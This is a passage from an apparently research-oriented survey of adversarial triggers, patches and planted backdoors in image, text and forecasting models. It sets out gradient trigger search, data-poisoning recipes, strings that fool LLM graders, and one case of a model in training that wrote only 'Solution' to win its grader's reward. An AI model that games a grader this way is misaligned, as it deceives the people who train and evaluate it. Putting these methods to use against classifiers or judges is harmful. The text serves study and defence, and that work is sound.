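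The gap is wider for universal patches. White-box patches reached their target on 99.6% of new images for VGG16 and 94.9% for ResNet-50, compared with 70.8% and 30.4% for black-box patches. The white-box patches took 1,000 steps on 200 photographs each, or 200,000 runs with a gradient. If a run with a gradient takes about as much computation as three without, the white-box search used a fifth of the computation. The team did not set out to match the computation, but matching it would only strengthen the result, because the white-box search did better with less.

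Gradients don't always win. When the attack may change any 50 separate pixels and only has to cause some error, random search succeeded on 98.2% of images against VGG16 and the best white-box attack on 87.0%. Choosing 50 pixels out of 50,000 is a matter of picking a combination, and a gradient is a poor guide to that. (A white-box attacker could, of course, run the random search too.)

These results concern gradients and don't show whether understanding a network's features helps. Of the tests that address that question, the one by Gandelsman and colleagues comes closest to giving each method equal resources, since each produced the same number of pictures. The method guided by neurons did best. Croce, Yang, Wei, Wiles, Gao and their colleagues do not report a test against SNAFUE or against people working from an atlas.

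SNAFUE lacks a control with random library pictures, which would be easy to run with the same number of model runs. The 76,000 runs that SNAFUE uses for one pair are enough to test 1,520 random pictures, each pasted into all 50 source photographs.

At the baseline rate in their table, the method of Wiles and colleagues would find only about one fly labeled "bee" among the same number of generated images, 76,000, which is too few to describe a pattern. Someone who guessed that a flower might matter could confirm it with 2,800 images. For a rare error, most of the work is in finding the idea, and looking inside the network might reduce that work.

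## Trigger words for text classifiers

A gradient search improves a patch through thousands of tiny changes to its pixels. Text is made of discrete words, so an attacker has to swap whole words and can use the gradient only to pick which swaps to try.

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. For each token in a fixed vocabulary, the model stores a learned vector called the token embedding. (This vector is the model's input, unlike the late-layer embeddings that SNAFUE compares.)

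Text has no exact equivalent of the faint changes used to attack image classifiers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that a reader can always tell two different texts apart, so it requires attacks to meet linguistic constraints such as preserving meaning and grammar. A trigger is more like a patch, since it adds words and leaves the original text unchanged.

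### Ranking replacement words with a gradient

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced gradient-guided replacement, at first for single characters. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that one run of the model and one gradient computation are enough to estimate which replacement would raise the model's error most.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this idea to find short token sequences that cause a chosen output when placed in front of many different texts. For classification, they optimised each trigger on texts of one class, so the triggers are class-universal. The search minimises

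L = E[ −log P(target | a; x) ]

where a; x is the trigger a followed by the text x, and E averages over texts of the source class. This is Brown and colleagues' patch objective with the sign reversed and a fixed position. The search runs as follows:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with the word "the".
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of source-class texts, run the model and compute L.
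3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the embedding e_i of each trigger token.
4. Score every word in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, by (e′ − e_i)·∇L. The lowest score predicts the largest fall in the loss.
5. From left to right, try the best 20 or so candidates at each position, run the model on them, and keep the trigger with the lowest actual loss.
6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

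Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "the", "tapping" and "window", with embeddings (1, 1), (−1, 2) and (0, 3). The trigger is currently "the", the loss is 2.0 and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). The score for "tapping" is −2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.3) = −1.1.

| Word | Change in embedding | Score | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| tapping | (−2, 1) | −1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
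| window | (−1, 2) | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The estimate slightly favours "tapping", but running the model shows that "window" is better. The gradient gives the slope at "the", and the other words may be too far away for that slope to hold. Step 5 therefore tests several candidates, which Wallace and colleagues found greatly improves the results.

They also tried beam search, which keeps several partly updated triggers at each position instead of only the best one. It made little or no difference for classification, so their word-level attacks on classifiers keep just one trigger. It helped considerably on a harder task, answering questions by selecting words from a passage.

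Scoring the whole vocabulary requires one dot product per word, which in total takes less compute than a single run of the model. Testing every word directly would take 20,000 runs per text for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. That is slow but possible for a one-word trigger, and it requires no gradients.

### Film reviews

Wallace and colleagues first attacked models that label film reviews as positive or negative. They excluded words that express sentiment from their triggers, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review could change its correct label.

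The three-word trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Because there are only two classes, every new error is a prediction of the target class, so the drop of 57 percentage points is also the attack's success rate. When the target was "positive", the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. When the target was "negative", a one-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

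Few people would guess these words, and what they reveal about the model is unclear. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in the review dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. The model may have learned from a handful of reviews to link a rare word strongly to a label, but the experiment did not test this.

### Inference between two sentences

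The triggers for natural language inference are easier to understand. In this task, a model classifies a hypothesis by whether it follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the standard dataset, SNLI, paid workers wrote hypotheses for each label. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradiction states that she is not taking money for them.

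Wallace and colleagues placed a single word in front of the hypothesis. The table shows how one of their models, called Decomposable Attention, labelled the test pairs. (In the paper's version of this table, the entailment and neutral figures for neutral pairs appear to be swapped. They are corrected here to match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper.)

| Correct label | Added word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
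|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% |
| Neutral | none | 11.7% | 79.7% | 8.6% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.0% | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| Contradiction | none | 5.1% | 10.1% | 84.8% |
| Contradiction | impress | 0.2% | 36.0% | 63.8% |

One word can change a model's prediction for nearly all entailment pairs to either of the other labels. Predictions for contradiction pairs are much harder to change, and triggers almost never change a prediction to "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because the shared words differ from pair to pair.

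Some of these errors are debatable. "Nobody" in front of a sentence can be read as a clumsy negation, which makes "contradiction" a reasonable answer. The trigger "joyously" adds a detail that few premises support, so "neutral" would be correct for a pair that was previously an entailment. "Championship" is a more convincing example because it has no obvious meaning in front of most sentences. The paper reports no test in which people relabelled the altered pairs.

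### The same words from counting

To find out why the triggers work, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the SNLI hypotheses goes with each label. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

If a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of hypotheses are contradictions, then by chance alone 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions that contain the word. If the actual share is 0.9%, the PMI is log(2.7), or about 1.

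The search found "nobody", which has the highest PMI of any word for contradiction, and "sleeping" and "cats", which rank above 99.9% of words. Workers who needed a quick contradiction apparently often wrote that nobody was there, or that the person in the premise was asleep. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) had already shown that a simple classifier can do well on such datasets without seeing the premise.

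These word patterns, called annotation artefacts, correlate with labels in text data much as noodles correlate with woks in images. The evidence for this correlation is better than for SNAFUE's tricycles, because Wallace and colleagues counted how often the words appear with each label.

An attacker can also choose triggers from these counts. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked", which all have high PMI with contradiction, reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%. The five best words from the gradient search reduced it to between 0.1% and 1.1%. An attacker with the training data but no access to the model can therefore do almost as well as one with the weights. The gradient triggers also worked on a third model that the search had not used, as one would expect if the training data makes the triggers work.

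In the question-answering task, each trigger contained the answer the attacker wanted the model to select, surrounded by other words. The table gives the share of questions for which the model selected exactly that answer.

| Question type | Answer alone | Surrounding words from counts | Surrounding words from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
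| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

Here the gradient search found combinations that counting words did not. The comparison slightly favours the gradient search, because the team tried only 20 count-based triggers per question type and picked the one with the best average over five models. But that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 15 to 32 points.

Newer work still finds these artefacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only SNLI hypotheses. Its remedy is to give less weight in training to examples that such a model can already label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artefacts in hypotheses written by language models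 instead of paid workers.

### Searching for fluent triggers

A search that updates each token separately tends to produce nonsense (*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, 2026). In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a text generator to search for triggers that read like ordinary English, much as others had used an image generator to make patches.

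Their generator turns a random noise vector n into a latent vector, and a decoder turns the latent vector into a phrase. The attack changes n in the direction that increases the classifier's loss on the correct label:

n_new = Π[ n + η·∇L ]

Here η is the step size, and Π moves the result back to within a distance of 10 from the starting vector if it has gone further. This limit keeps the search among noise vectors that give readable phrases. Because the decoder chooses discrete words, Song and colleagues use a smooth approximation of that choice to pass the gradient through it. They run 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting vectors, then pick the phrase with the lowest value of

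classifier accuracy + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss

The language model GPT-2 assigns a low loss to predictable text, so the second term favours fluent phrases. The attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. This amounts to a targeted attack for film reviews, where only one label is wrong, but not for inference, where two are.

The table compares their eight-word triggers with those from Wallace and colleagues' method. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

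| Texts attacked | No trigger | Fluent trigger | Token-by-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Contradiction | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

Making triggers fluent shrinks the drop in classifier accuracy by at most 12 points. When people compared the triggers alone, they found the fluent one more natural 78% of the time and the other one 11% of the time. But the fluent triggers are still far from normal English. One trigger for positive reviews is "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". When people judged single texts, they called 44% of those with fluent triggers natural, compared with 23% for the other method and 83% for real text.

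A fluent phrase also has a meaning, which can change the correct label. The trigger for entailment pairs is "some black women taking the photo last month". Most premises don't support this, so adding it to the start of a hypothesis may make "entailment" the wrong label. The drop to 0% is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the model than the result for film reviews, where the trigger is a phrase about windows that doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.

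### People searching with and without a tool

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Given three sentences of a story and a possible fourth, the classifier decided whether the fourth introduced an injury. Human contractors then searched for injuries that the classifier would label as safe. This is a targeted attack, but each contractor rewrote one story at a time instead of finding a trigger that works on many.

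Some contractors used a tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients, which were the most likely to affect the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements from a language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

Ziegler and colleagues did adversarial training by adding the successful attacks, along with reworded copies, to the training data. The table shows the average time to find one new failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

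| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The tool cut search time by about 35% on the original classifier and 41% on the retrained one. Adversarial training roughly doubled the search time with or without the tool.

This comparison, which the copy/paste studies lack, supports guided search but doesn't show that the guidance came from the model's internals. Only the highlighting needs gradients, since anyone who can query the classifier could produce the sorted list of replacements by testing each one. Ziegler and colleagues leave measuring each feature's separate value to future work.

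Adversarial training changed the search time but not the results of ordinary testing, where the classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious examples from the normal distribution both before and after. The retrained classifier was still vulnerable to determined attackers. Contractors mostly found borderline cases, but the researchers, using the same tool with other strategies, could still write examples with direct injuries that it missed.

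Checking the results took a lot of work. Contractors were supposed to submit only texts they believed described an injury, but labellers agreed with them on just 46% of the training examples written without the tool and 62% of those written with it.

### Language models as graders

Gradient-guided triggers remain in use. *TROPT* (2026) optimises one against a classifier that screens messages for hidden instructions to an AI system. It averages over several messages at each step, as Wallace and colleagues did. The resulting trigger is again a string of unrelated word fragments.

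Much recent work attacks language models used as graders. Such a model reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs "yes" if the response is correct. Developers use these outputs as rewards when training other models. In a targeted attack on a grader, the source class is wrong responses and the target class is "yes".

Zhao, Liu and colleagues found such triggers by accident (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). A model in training had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", which its grader accepted. They then tested ten minimal responses on five datasets. On average, LLaMA3-70B accepted them 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 12% and GPT-o1 6%.

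One of the ten responses was a single blank space, which serves as a control. On a set of competition mathematics problems, LLaMA3-70B accepted the blank 95% of the time and "Solution" 90%, so the word itself had no clear effect. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the blank 18% of the time but "Solution" 91%, so the word was a trigger for this grader.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automates the search for trigger words without using gradients. It has the grader predict how a solution might begin, keeps the most likely short continuations, and tests which ones change the grader's verdict to "yes". The search found ordinary text, such as "Okay,", which on its own made the grader Qwen3-30B accept 50% to 87% of responses it had previously rejected, depending on the dataset.

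For 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset, at least one of the strings worked on over 90% of the questions. By the same measure, the ten responses from Zhao and colleagues averaged 97% on school mathematics and 54% to 72% on the other three datasets. But the search made far more attempts, with 936 strings in one case. The median string worked on only 30% of questions.

These rates also come from replacing the whole response with the string. When the team added the strings to a complete but wrong solution, which is closer to adding a trigger, the average rate was 58% for one specialised grader, 28% for a small Llama model and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma models.

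Other graders return a score instead of a verdict. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write high-scoring nonsense, using only the scores as feedback. In one setting, a leading grader of this kind scored all 800 nonsense texts higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random tokens never beat those answers, so the grader doesn't simply give unfamiliar text high scores. Both papers' searches worked without gradients, but neither paper compares its method with a gradient search using equal resources.

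Attacks can also use readable text. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language often raises the scores of flawed solutions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists an earlier attack that used phrases of two to five tokens. The phrases were found on one model but also inflated the scores given by other models.

### A version of SNAFUE for phrases

In 2022, Casper and colleagues proposed a text version of SNAFUE. The attacker would use gradients to find a change to the model's internal activations that produces the target label, since words are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. The attacker would then search a library of natural phrases for those with similar activations. For an attack that turns entailment into contradiction, the search might return phrases about empty rooms or sleeping people, which a person could summarise.

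The proposed method has no known published implementation. The nearest equivalent is a small experiment in which Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases with text embeddings similar to those of their known triggers. One result, "mental process", made GPT-4o accept 16% of wrong responses on school mathematics problems, compared with 21% for the original "Thought process:". That search must start from a working trigger, whereas the proposed method would need only a source class and a target class.

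A text version would also face a strong baseline. Testing 20,000 single words on 50 source texts takes a million runs of the classifier, which is practical for a small model. On SNLI, counting words in the training data can identify triggers without running the classifier. The method would be most useful for longer phrases, because there are far too many to test one by one.

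## Planted triggers as a test of interpretability tools

When SNAFUE finds no working photograph for a pair of classes, nobody knows whether it missed one or there were none to find. The same doubt applies to any search for accidental errors, because no one has a complete list of the errors a network makes.

Researchers can create such a list by planting triggers themselves. They might train a network to label images containing a fork as "cicada", show a tool's output to people who don't know this, and count how many identify the trigger. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* adds that planted triggers are useful because they are novel features, much like the unknown faults that a test set tends to miss.

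### How data poisoning plants a trigger

Data poisoning means changing some training examples so that a network learns something false. To link a smiley face to "bullfrog", an attacker pastes the face onto a few hundred training photographs of other things, changes their labels to "bullfrog", and trains the network on the altered set. Ordinary photographs don't contain the face, so no other training example pairs it with a different label.

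The benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* uses a ResNet-50 with 12 known triggers of three types:

- **Patches.** The team pasted a small picture at a random position, covering about 8% of the image. They varied its colours, added noise and blurred its edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn that a sharp edge means the target.
- **Styles.** They redrew the whole photograph with the colours and texture of another picture, such as elephant skin.
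- **Objects.** They used a pretrained detector to find training photographs that already contained an object, such as a fork, and changed only the label.

Each patch or style trigger used 1 in 3,000 training images, and each object trigger used about 1 in 1,500. Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one source class. For each photograph of a wallet with a green star and the label "orangutan", the team added the star to a photograph of something else and left that photograph's correct label unchanged. Without these counterexamples, the network could have learned that a star alone means "orangutan".

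| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | patch | any | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | patch | any | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | patch | wallet | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | patch | red wolf | goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | style | any | vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | style | any | ice cream | 100% |
| Jelly beans | style | piggy bank | ruler | 96.0% |
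| Wood grain | style | ladle | capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | object | any | cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | object | any | bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | object | any | cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | object | any | spoonbill | 42.8% |

The training took two passes through ImageNet and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points. The object triggers are much weaker than the others, perhaps because many photographs with forks kept their original labels.

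### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A defender who suspects a planted trigger can try to compute it. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for the smallest change that sends images of any class to a target t. It uses the same masking operation as a patch attack, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, but the search chooses the mask m as well as the pattern p:

minimise E[ −log P(t | x′) ] + λ·Σ m_i

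Each value m_i lies between 0 and 1, and the last term penalises every pixel the mask covers. The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. If four classes need masks of 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels and a fifth needs only 12, the fifth is probably the target of a planted trigger, because such a small change should not be enough to switch the classifier's output to that class.

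TABOR, which Guo and colleagues published in the same year, adds further penalties on the size and norm of the reconstructed trigger:

minimise E[ −log P(t | x′) ] + λ·R(m, p)

Guo and colleagues recovered triggers of a few pixels this way but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. This may be because the penalty favours the smallest pattern that works. Optimised adversarial patches that cover only 3% to 5% of an image can fool an ImageNet network, so the penalty would favour one of these over a planted patch that covers 8%. Mirzaei (2025) notes in *DISTIL* that searches over pixels often produce adversarial noise instead of the true trigger, which also leads to false alarms on clean networks.

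Styles pose a different problem because no single pattern p can reproduce them, even with a mask that covers the whole image. The formula adds the same p to every image, whereas style transfer changes each pixel in a way that depends on the photograph.

A trigger tied to one source class barely improves a search objective averaged over all classes. If the green star works only on wallets, it changes the prediction to "orangutan" for about one in 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The defender could search each source-target pair separately, but ImageNet has 999,000 such pairs, compared with 1,000 target classes. The benchmark removed this difficulty by giving the search methods the source class.

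### Saliency maps against an edge detector

A saliency method marks the pixels of an image that mattered most to the network's output. It can't generate a picture of a trigger, such as a fork, so it is useful only to someone who already has an image containing the trigger. The benchmark tested each of 16 saliency methods on 100 photographs with planted patches and measured how closely the method's map matched the patch's location. It used the ResNet-50 first and then a VGG19 with the same patches.

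The baseline was an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Only one of the 16 saliency methods, occlusion, consistently did better. Five others did slightly better on average, and the remaining ten did not.

Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Covering a planted patch removes the trigger, so confidence in the target class should drop sharply. The team warns that the method has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together.

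The measure is a little unfair to all 16 methods. A network might react only to the eyes of the smiley face, and a map that correctly marked just the eyes would match the whole patch poorly. But an edge detector doesn't use any information about the network, so a method that can't beat it offers little help in finding a trigger.

### Nine ways of picturing a trigger

The main test used methods that create or find pictures without needing an example of the trigger:

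- TABOR
- feature visualisation, in four versions
- Brown and colleagues' pixel patches
- feature-level patches, made by changing an image generator's activations
- a new variant that retrains the generator itself, so that it can produce many different patches
- SNAFUE

Two of the four versions of feature visualisation maximised the target's logit, and two maximised the activation of neurons inside the network. In each pair, one version built the image from waves (a Fourier representation), and the other used a small network that turns pixel coordinates into colours (a CPPN).

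Each method produced 100 pictures per trigger, and the team kept the ten with the best loss. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the true trigger from eight options. Nine groups of 100 saw the pictures from one method each, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best average was 49%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, they recognised it in about 42% of cases, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 ≈ 0.49. The best single methods were SNAFUE, the two kinds of feature-level patch, and the CPPN version of feature visualisation for the target's logit. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods worked best overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

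TABOR and the two Fourier versions gave no convincing sign of success. The Fourier and CPPN versions produced different results even though both maximised the same logit of the same network, which suggests that the way a method generates its image can matter as much as the information it takes from the network.

No method reliably revealed the style triggers. These triggers change the whole image, but the patch methods produce only a small patch, which can show just a fragment of a texture such as wood grain.

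The team also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, which matched the pictures to the eight options. People did better than CLIP and were more consistent.

### Why inner neurons were less helpful

Visualising neurons inside the network worked less well than visualising the target's output neuron. The team suggests that a network usually represents a trigger through several neurons together. Pictures of ten separate neurons also contain many features unrelated to the trigger.

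The way they chose the neurons may have contributed. They ran validation photographs through the network, doubled each activation in the penultimate layer in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target's logit most on average. Doubling neuron j adds its weight times its activation, so the ranking uses

score_j = w_tj · (mean of f_j over the photographs)

Suppose one neuron responds to insect wings, with a weight of 0.5 for "cicada" and a mean activation of 0.8. Its score is the product of the two, 0.4. Another neuron responds to forks and has a weight of 2, but it is active in only one photograph in 100, with an activation of 4. Its mean activation is 0.04 and its score is 0.08, so it ranks below the wing neuron, even though a fork adds 8 to the cicada logit whenever it appears. A neuron that responds to a rare trigger can easily rank below the top ten.

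This result is evidence against only one way of using inner neurons. SNAFUE, one of the leading methods, also relies on penultimate-layer activations, but it uses all of them at once.

The benchmark has no purely black-box baseline. Someone could paste ten photographs of each of 1,000 everyday objects onto ten ordinary pictures and record the network's label for every combination. This would take 100,000 runs of the network and test all the possible targets at once. It might well reveal that pasting in a fork makes the network label a picture "cicada", and comparing the interpretability tools with this baseline would show how much access to gradients and activations helps.

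### Four new methods in the 2024 competition

The same team then invited others to beat the 49%. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and offered $4,000 for the best method. Entrants had to supply ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers tested these submissions on 100 people, as before. Casper and colleagues describe four entries.

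**Prototype Generation**, by Tagade and Rumbelow, changes the pixels of an image to match what the network associates with the target class. It applies few restrictions, so that the image reflects the network more than the method's own assumptions. Its objective also rewards variety between images, in the hope that some will show the trigger. Maximising the logit tended to hide the trigger behind the ordinary features of the class, so Tagade and Rumbelow optimised cosine similarity instead, though this didn't fully solve the problem.

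**TextCAVs**, by Nicolson, produces words instead of pictures. It trains a linear layer that converts CLIP's text vectors into the activation space of the network under test. A word c then has a vector v_c in that space, and the network's sensitivity to it for class k is

S(c, k) = v_c · ∇_h z_k

where ∇_h z_k is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the activations. Nicolson computed the same number for an ordinary ImageNet network and ranked the words by the difference. Suppose the sensitivity of "cicada" to "insect" is 8 in both networks, while its sensitivity to "fork" is 3 in the poisoned network and 0.2 in the clean one. "Insect" has the higher sensitivity, but its difference is 0, so "fork" ranks first with 2.8.

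**FEUD**, by Moore and colleagues, starts with a gradient search for a patch. The loss penalises fine-grained patterns and resemblance to the target, and rewards contrast. A model based on CLIP then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model redraws it using that description.

**RFLA-Gen2**, by Yun and colleagues, retrains BigGAN to produce patches that cause the target label without looking like the target. It also uses a clean network for comparison. If poisoning has made the network confuse "cicada" with classes that look like forks, the method favours patches that the network assigns to one of those classes.

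RFLA-Gen2 set a new record on the benchmark, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives FEUD's result for each trigger. These results average about 45%, which was too low to beat the old record, so RFLA-Gen2 was the only entry to do so.

| Type of trigger | Success rates of the planted triggers | People who chose correctly with FEUD | Average |
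|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% to 98% | 82%, 92%, 45%, 17% | 59% |
| Style | 82% to 100% | 13%, 5%, 27%, 5% | 12.5% |
| Object | 31% to 43% | 85%, 3%, 88%, 76% | 63% |

For styles, people's average accuracy equals the 12.5% expected from random guessing. They identified the apple, which FEUD described as "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", only 3% of the time. This is clearly below chance, so the pictures led people away from the right answer. A diffusion model can turn an unclear patch into a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

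The results vary so much between triggers that a different set of 12 triggers of the same kinds could easily have produced an average ten points higher or lower. Small differences between methods on this benchmark may therefore reflect the choice of triggers more than the methods themselves.

### Guessing four secret triggers

Choosing among eight options is easier than naming a trigger from scratch. The network also contained four secret object triggers, for which entrants knew only the target classes. They could use any method but had one guess per trigger.

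| Entry | Target: lawn mower | Target: drum | Target: coho salmon | Target: punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| **Correct answer** | **spoon** | **carrot** | **chair** | **potted plant** |

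The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct answers, so RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four triggers. FEUD and Prototype Generation each found three, and SNAFUE found one.

Two of SNAFUE's wrong answers make sense, because a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags. Photographs of barrels may push this network towards "drum", just as adding a cat to a picture of an envelope pushes it towards "carton". The competition counts these answers as wrong because nobody planted them, although SNAFUE is meant to find natural associations of this kind. Pasting barrels and boxing gloves into ordinary photographs would show whether they affect the network's classifications or SNAFUE was mistaken.

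### The advantage of a clean copy

The two entries that found every secret trigger were also the two that compared the poisoned network with a clean one. Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison made the difference, but the explanation is plausible because subtracting a clean network's responses removes what both networks respond to, such as barrels for "drum", and leaves whatever the poisoning added.

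The same subtraction would hide natural errors. If two networks learned from the same photographs to associate noodles with woks, the difference between their sensitivities to "noodles" would be close to zero. A defender could train the second network on different data, but then many harmless differences would also appear.

Clean copies exist in some real cases. For example, a company might release a trusted model, let a contractor adapt it, and want to check what changed. But there is usually no version of the network known to be free of the natural errors that copy/paste attacks exploit.

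### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI research programme in 2020. Teams built detectors that estimated whether a network contained a planted trigger. Most of the tests didn't require the detectors to describe the trigger.

Reese and colleagues report two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the network. It is fast and did best on smaller models. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse and TABOR, needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful, especially on larger models.

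Combining detectors helped here too. In one round, a combination of all eligible detectors had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. This gap is stronger evidence for using several methods than the small advantage in the picture survey.

Some clean networks regularly caused false alarms. In most of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean networks. These networks tended to have had more training against faint adversarial changes, but not in every round. They may contain natural weaknesses that look like planted triggers, or the detectors may work poorly on networks trained in unusual ways.

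The programme also tested whether sparse autoencoders could isolate a planted trigger, the word "playfully", in a question-answering model. Researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the model's 12 layers, then compared which features were active in texts with and without the trigger. In several layers, the trigger seemed to change the active features more in the poisoned model than in a clean one. But a harmless control word, "talkative", gave similar results, so the experiment provided no evidence of a feature specific to the trigger.

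Linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations did much better. They distinguished inputs that set off the planted behaviour from inputs that did not with a median score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the researchers trained them on examples containing the trigger, so a classifier of this kind can show where in the network the planted behaviour appears but can't discover an unknown trigger.

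### Triggers in spacecraft forecasts

In a 2025 competition run by the European Space Agency, 217 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 models that forecast spacecraft measurements (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026, *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*). Each model had one trigger, a short curve in up to three measurement channels. When the curve appeared in the input, the model repeated it in its forecast. The teams knew the length of the triggers and this basic behaviour, and they had the clean model from which the organisers had made the others.

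The organisers scored each reconstruction by its average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, so lower is better. A flat line of zeros scored 0.173, and a gradient search adapted from Neural Cleanse scored 0.150. The winner scored 0.044, and about half of the teams failed to beat the flat line.

Neural Cleanse penalises large triggers, but the organisers' adapted search rewarded them. A model "repeats" an empty trigger perfectly, so penalising size would have led the search to return an empty trigger.

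The winner, who competed as AmbrosM, started with 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, then adjusted the best one with small changes and gradients. A further step used the fact that the model copies its trigger. If f is the model's forecast, X an ordinary input and δ the current guess, the update is

δ_new = f(X + δ) − f(X)

This update leaves the true trigger roughly unchanged, because the model adds the trigger to its forecast. If a guess is close enough, repeating the update can move it closer to the trigger.

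Knowing the weights was useful but not sufficient. One public solution treated the model as a black box and used an evolutionary search over simple shapes. It scored 0.095, well ahead of the organisers' gradient search. Good assumptions about the trigger's appearance helped more than gradients alone, although the winner used both.

A forecasting model with a planted trigger reproduces the trigger in its output, while an image classifier returns only a label such as "cicada", which gives no direct hint that the trigger is a fork.

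### Are planted triggers too easy?

Poisoning tends to create an unusually strong link between a trigger and its target, so a method that finds planted triggers may still miss real faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues acknowledge this objection and call tests with planted triggers a basic sanity check.

An experiment in the TrojAI programme supports the objection. Researchers optimised small patches on traffic signs for both clean and poisoned networks. Some patches on poisoned networks succeeded more than 80% of the time. When such a patch's source class had a planted trigger, the patch led to the planted target in 73% of cases, and most of these patches looked similar to the original trigger, although the search was not designed to find it. No patch exceeded 80% unless it shared a source or target class with a planted trigger,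 while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

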